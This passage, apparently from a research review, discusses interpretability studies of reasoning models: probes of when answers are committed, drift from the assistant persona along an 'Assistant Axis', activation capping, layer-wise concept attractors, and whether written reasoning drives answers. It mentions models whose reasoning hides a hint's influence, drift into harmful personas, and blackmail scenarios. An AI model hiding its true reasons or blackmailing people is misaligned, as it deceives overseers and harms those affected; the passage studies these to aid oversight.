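Boppana and colleagues also examined points where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They report in their abstract that these occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The difference is smaller than this suggests for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, where such points made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. Their timing relative to shifts in the probe's prediction was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often soon after a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond,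 and GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shift. Changing the length of the window also changed the results. A phrase like "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the likely answer has just changed, which agrees with what Du and colleagues found by resampling.

The mismatch also appears in other models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared nine models on seven benchmarks, using activations to estimate when a model had committed to an answer. On average, this estimate agreed with the arrival of the answer in the text on 61.9% of steps.

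### Drift away from the assistant character

Outputs from long conversations suggest that a model can gradually leave its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a matching change in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. Then they subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. They called the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*. A response's position along it measures how close the model is to its default character.

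In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model as the user, all three models stayed near their defaults when the topic was coding or writing. They drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. This happened with three different simulated users, so the activations support the impression of drift that readers get from the text.

Lu and colleagues also tested what predicts a response's position. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They infer that position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. The 10% figure is weak support for this, because the calculation left out the previous position, and nobody can predict a change well without knowing where it started.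 A regression on both the message and the previous position would be a better test.

If the latest message matters most, a conversation could stay in an unusual state because the partner keeps sending unusual messages. In self-play, each instance would keep the other in that state. But this can't be the full explanation for every model, since Claude Mythos Preview's replies kept changing when a user sent nothing but "hi".

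When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far away from the assistant end of the axis, both models began to write mystical, poetic prose. This may be relevant to the "spiritual bliss" conversations, because self-play might move a model in the same direction, but the study included neither self-play nor Claude. Ko and Geiping connect persona drift with attractors in conversation and suggest that, without a human partner, a model converges on the character that training reinforced most. Post-training is meant to reinforce the assistant, so this suggestion is hard to reconcile with drift away from it. Recording a model's position on the axis during self-play would show which way it moves.

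Lu and colleagues describe one conversation as showing an "Assistant attractor". They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position moved far from the default. Several requests for ordinary explanations then brought it back, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. To call the default an attractor in the sense used for runs, a researcher would have to show that the model also returns to it without such requests.

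Access to the activations also allowed an experiment that editing text cannot reproduce. *Activation capping* prevents the position on the axis from falling below a minimum τ. If h is the activation vector and v is the axis, scaled to length one, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. With τ = 5, a position of 3 moves up to 5, while a position of 7 stays the same. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to prompts designed to change the model's character by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings partly on these results, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. Still, this is evidence that the direction affects behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

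However, the axis leaves out much about a character besides its distance from the assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Researchers still have to read the outputs to find out which character has replaced the default.

### "Attractors" across layers

Some researchers use the word "attractor" for a process that happens before a model writes anything. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) studied how activations change from layer to layer as a model processes a prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions about *Harry Potter*, *Star Wars*, Narnia and *The Lord of the Rings* formed four separate clusters at layer 24, although the questions shared almost no keywords. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19.

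Chytas and Singh propose that a model's layers act like a repeated *contraction*, a mapping that brings points closer together, so that prompts about one concept end up in one small region. They treat the average activation of a concept's prompts as its attractor and use it to change the model's behaviour. When Llama 2 7B rewrote toxic comments, subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. It also lowered a score for overlap with reference texts from 73 to 61, so the rewrites lost some quality or kept less of the expected wording.

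These results show that the averages contain usable information about a concept. The evidence for contraction is weaker, because any network that represents the topic of a prompt will place prompts on the same topic near each other at some layer. Chytas and Singh also fitted a single repeated mapping to the activations, but in this model such a mapping has about 17 million adjustable numbers, so a good fit on a modest number of prompts is weak evidence for contraction. A more direct test would disturb the activations slightly and check whether the disturbance shrinks from layer to layer. Jaca and colleagues found that layers in two small models can enlarge such a disturbance.

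The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the output-based work on attractors. Prompts can converge inside the network while the model's answers remain varied, and a loop of repeated paraphrases can alternate between two texts whether or not the layers contract. To connect the two kinds of result, a researcher would have to track the activations over many rounds of such a loop. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* compares internals with outputs more directly, and found that how quickly a token's representation settles across the layers reflects how uncertain the model is about the token it generates.

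### Whether the written reasoning is the computation

Researchers disagree about how much of a reasoning model they have explained once they understand the distribution of texts it produces. Macar and colleagues argue that researchers need to explain this distribution. A single pass through a network is a fixed calculation, but a reasoning model randomly samples thousands of tokens, each of which becomes input for the next pass. They therefore describe the model as computing by sampling from a distribution of possible reasoning texts.

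Apart from rounding, a model's weights and the text so far fully determine its activations. If two runs on the same prompt reach different answers, the difference must have come from the tokens they sampled. To explain why one run went wrong, a researcher has to find those tokens, and resampling is a direct way to do so.

The opposing view is that the text is only a trace of a computation that happens elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a position paper in which Kambhampati's research group urges people to stop treating intermediate tokens as thinking. It also reports a study, co-authored by Weiyan Shi, in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely hurt performance.

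That study is weaker evidence than it may seem. Reasoning texts are repetitive, and models often write a removed idea again, so they can still reach the same answer after large cuts even if the text matters. In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, replacing one sentence with another that the model might have written often changed the answer, which would not happen if the text were only a trace. The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that the text describes its own causes. The reasoning that models wrote after a professor's hint carried the hint's influence to a new prompt without mentioning the professor.

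How much the written reasoning contributes to the answer also varies with the task. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's answer was usually predictable before most of the reasoning was written, so a large part of that text had little influence on the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer became predictable only as the reasoning grew longer, as one would expect if the reasoning helped determine it.

Even a complete account of the output distribution does not explain why each token has its probability. A lookup table that stored the same probabilities would produce the same reasoning texts, with the same forks and the same responses to edits, so an explanation based only on these would apply equally to the table. Resampling showed that GPT-3.5's answer changed when it wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". Finding out why "Mia" was the more probable token would require examining the network itself.
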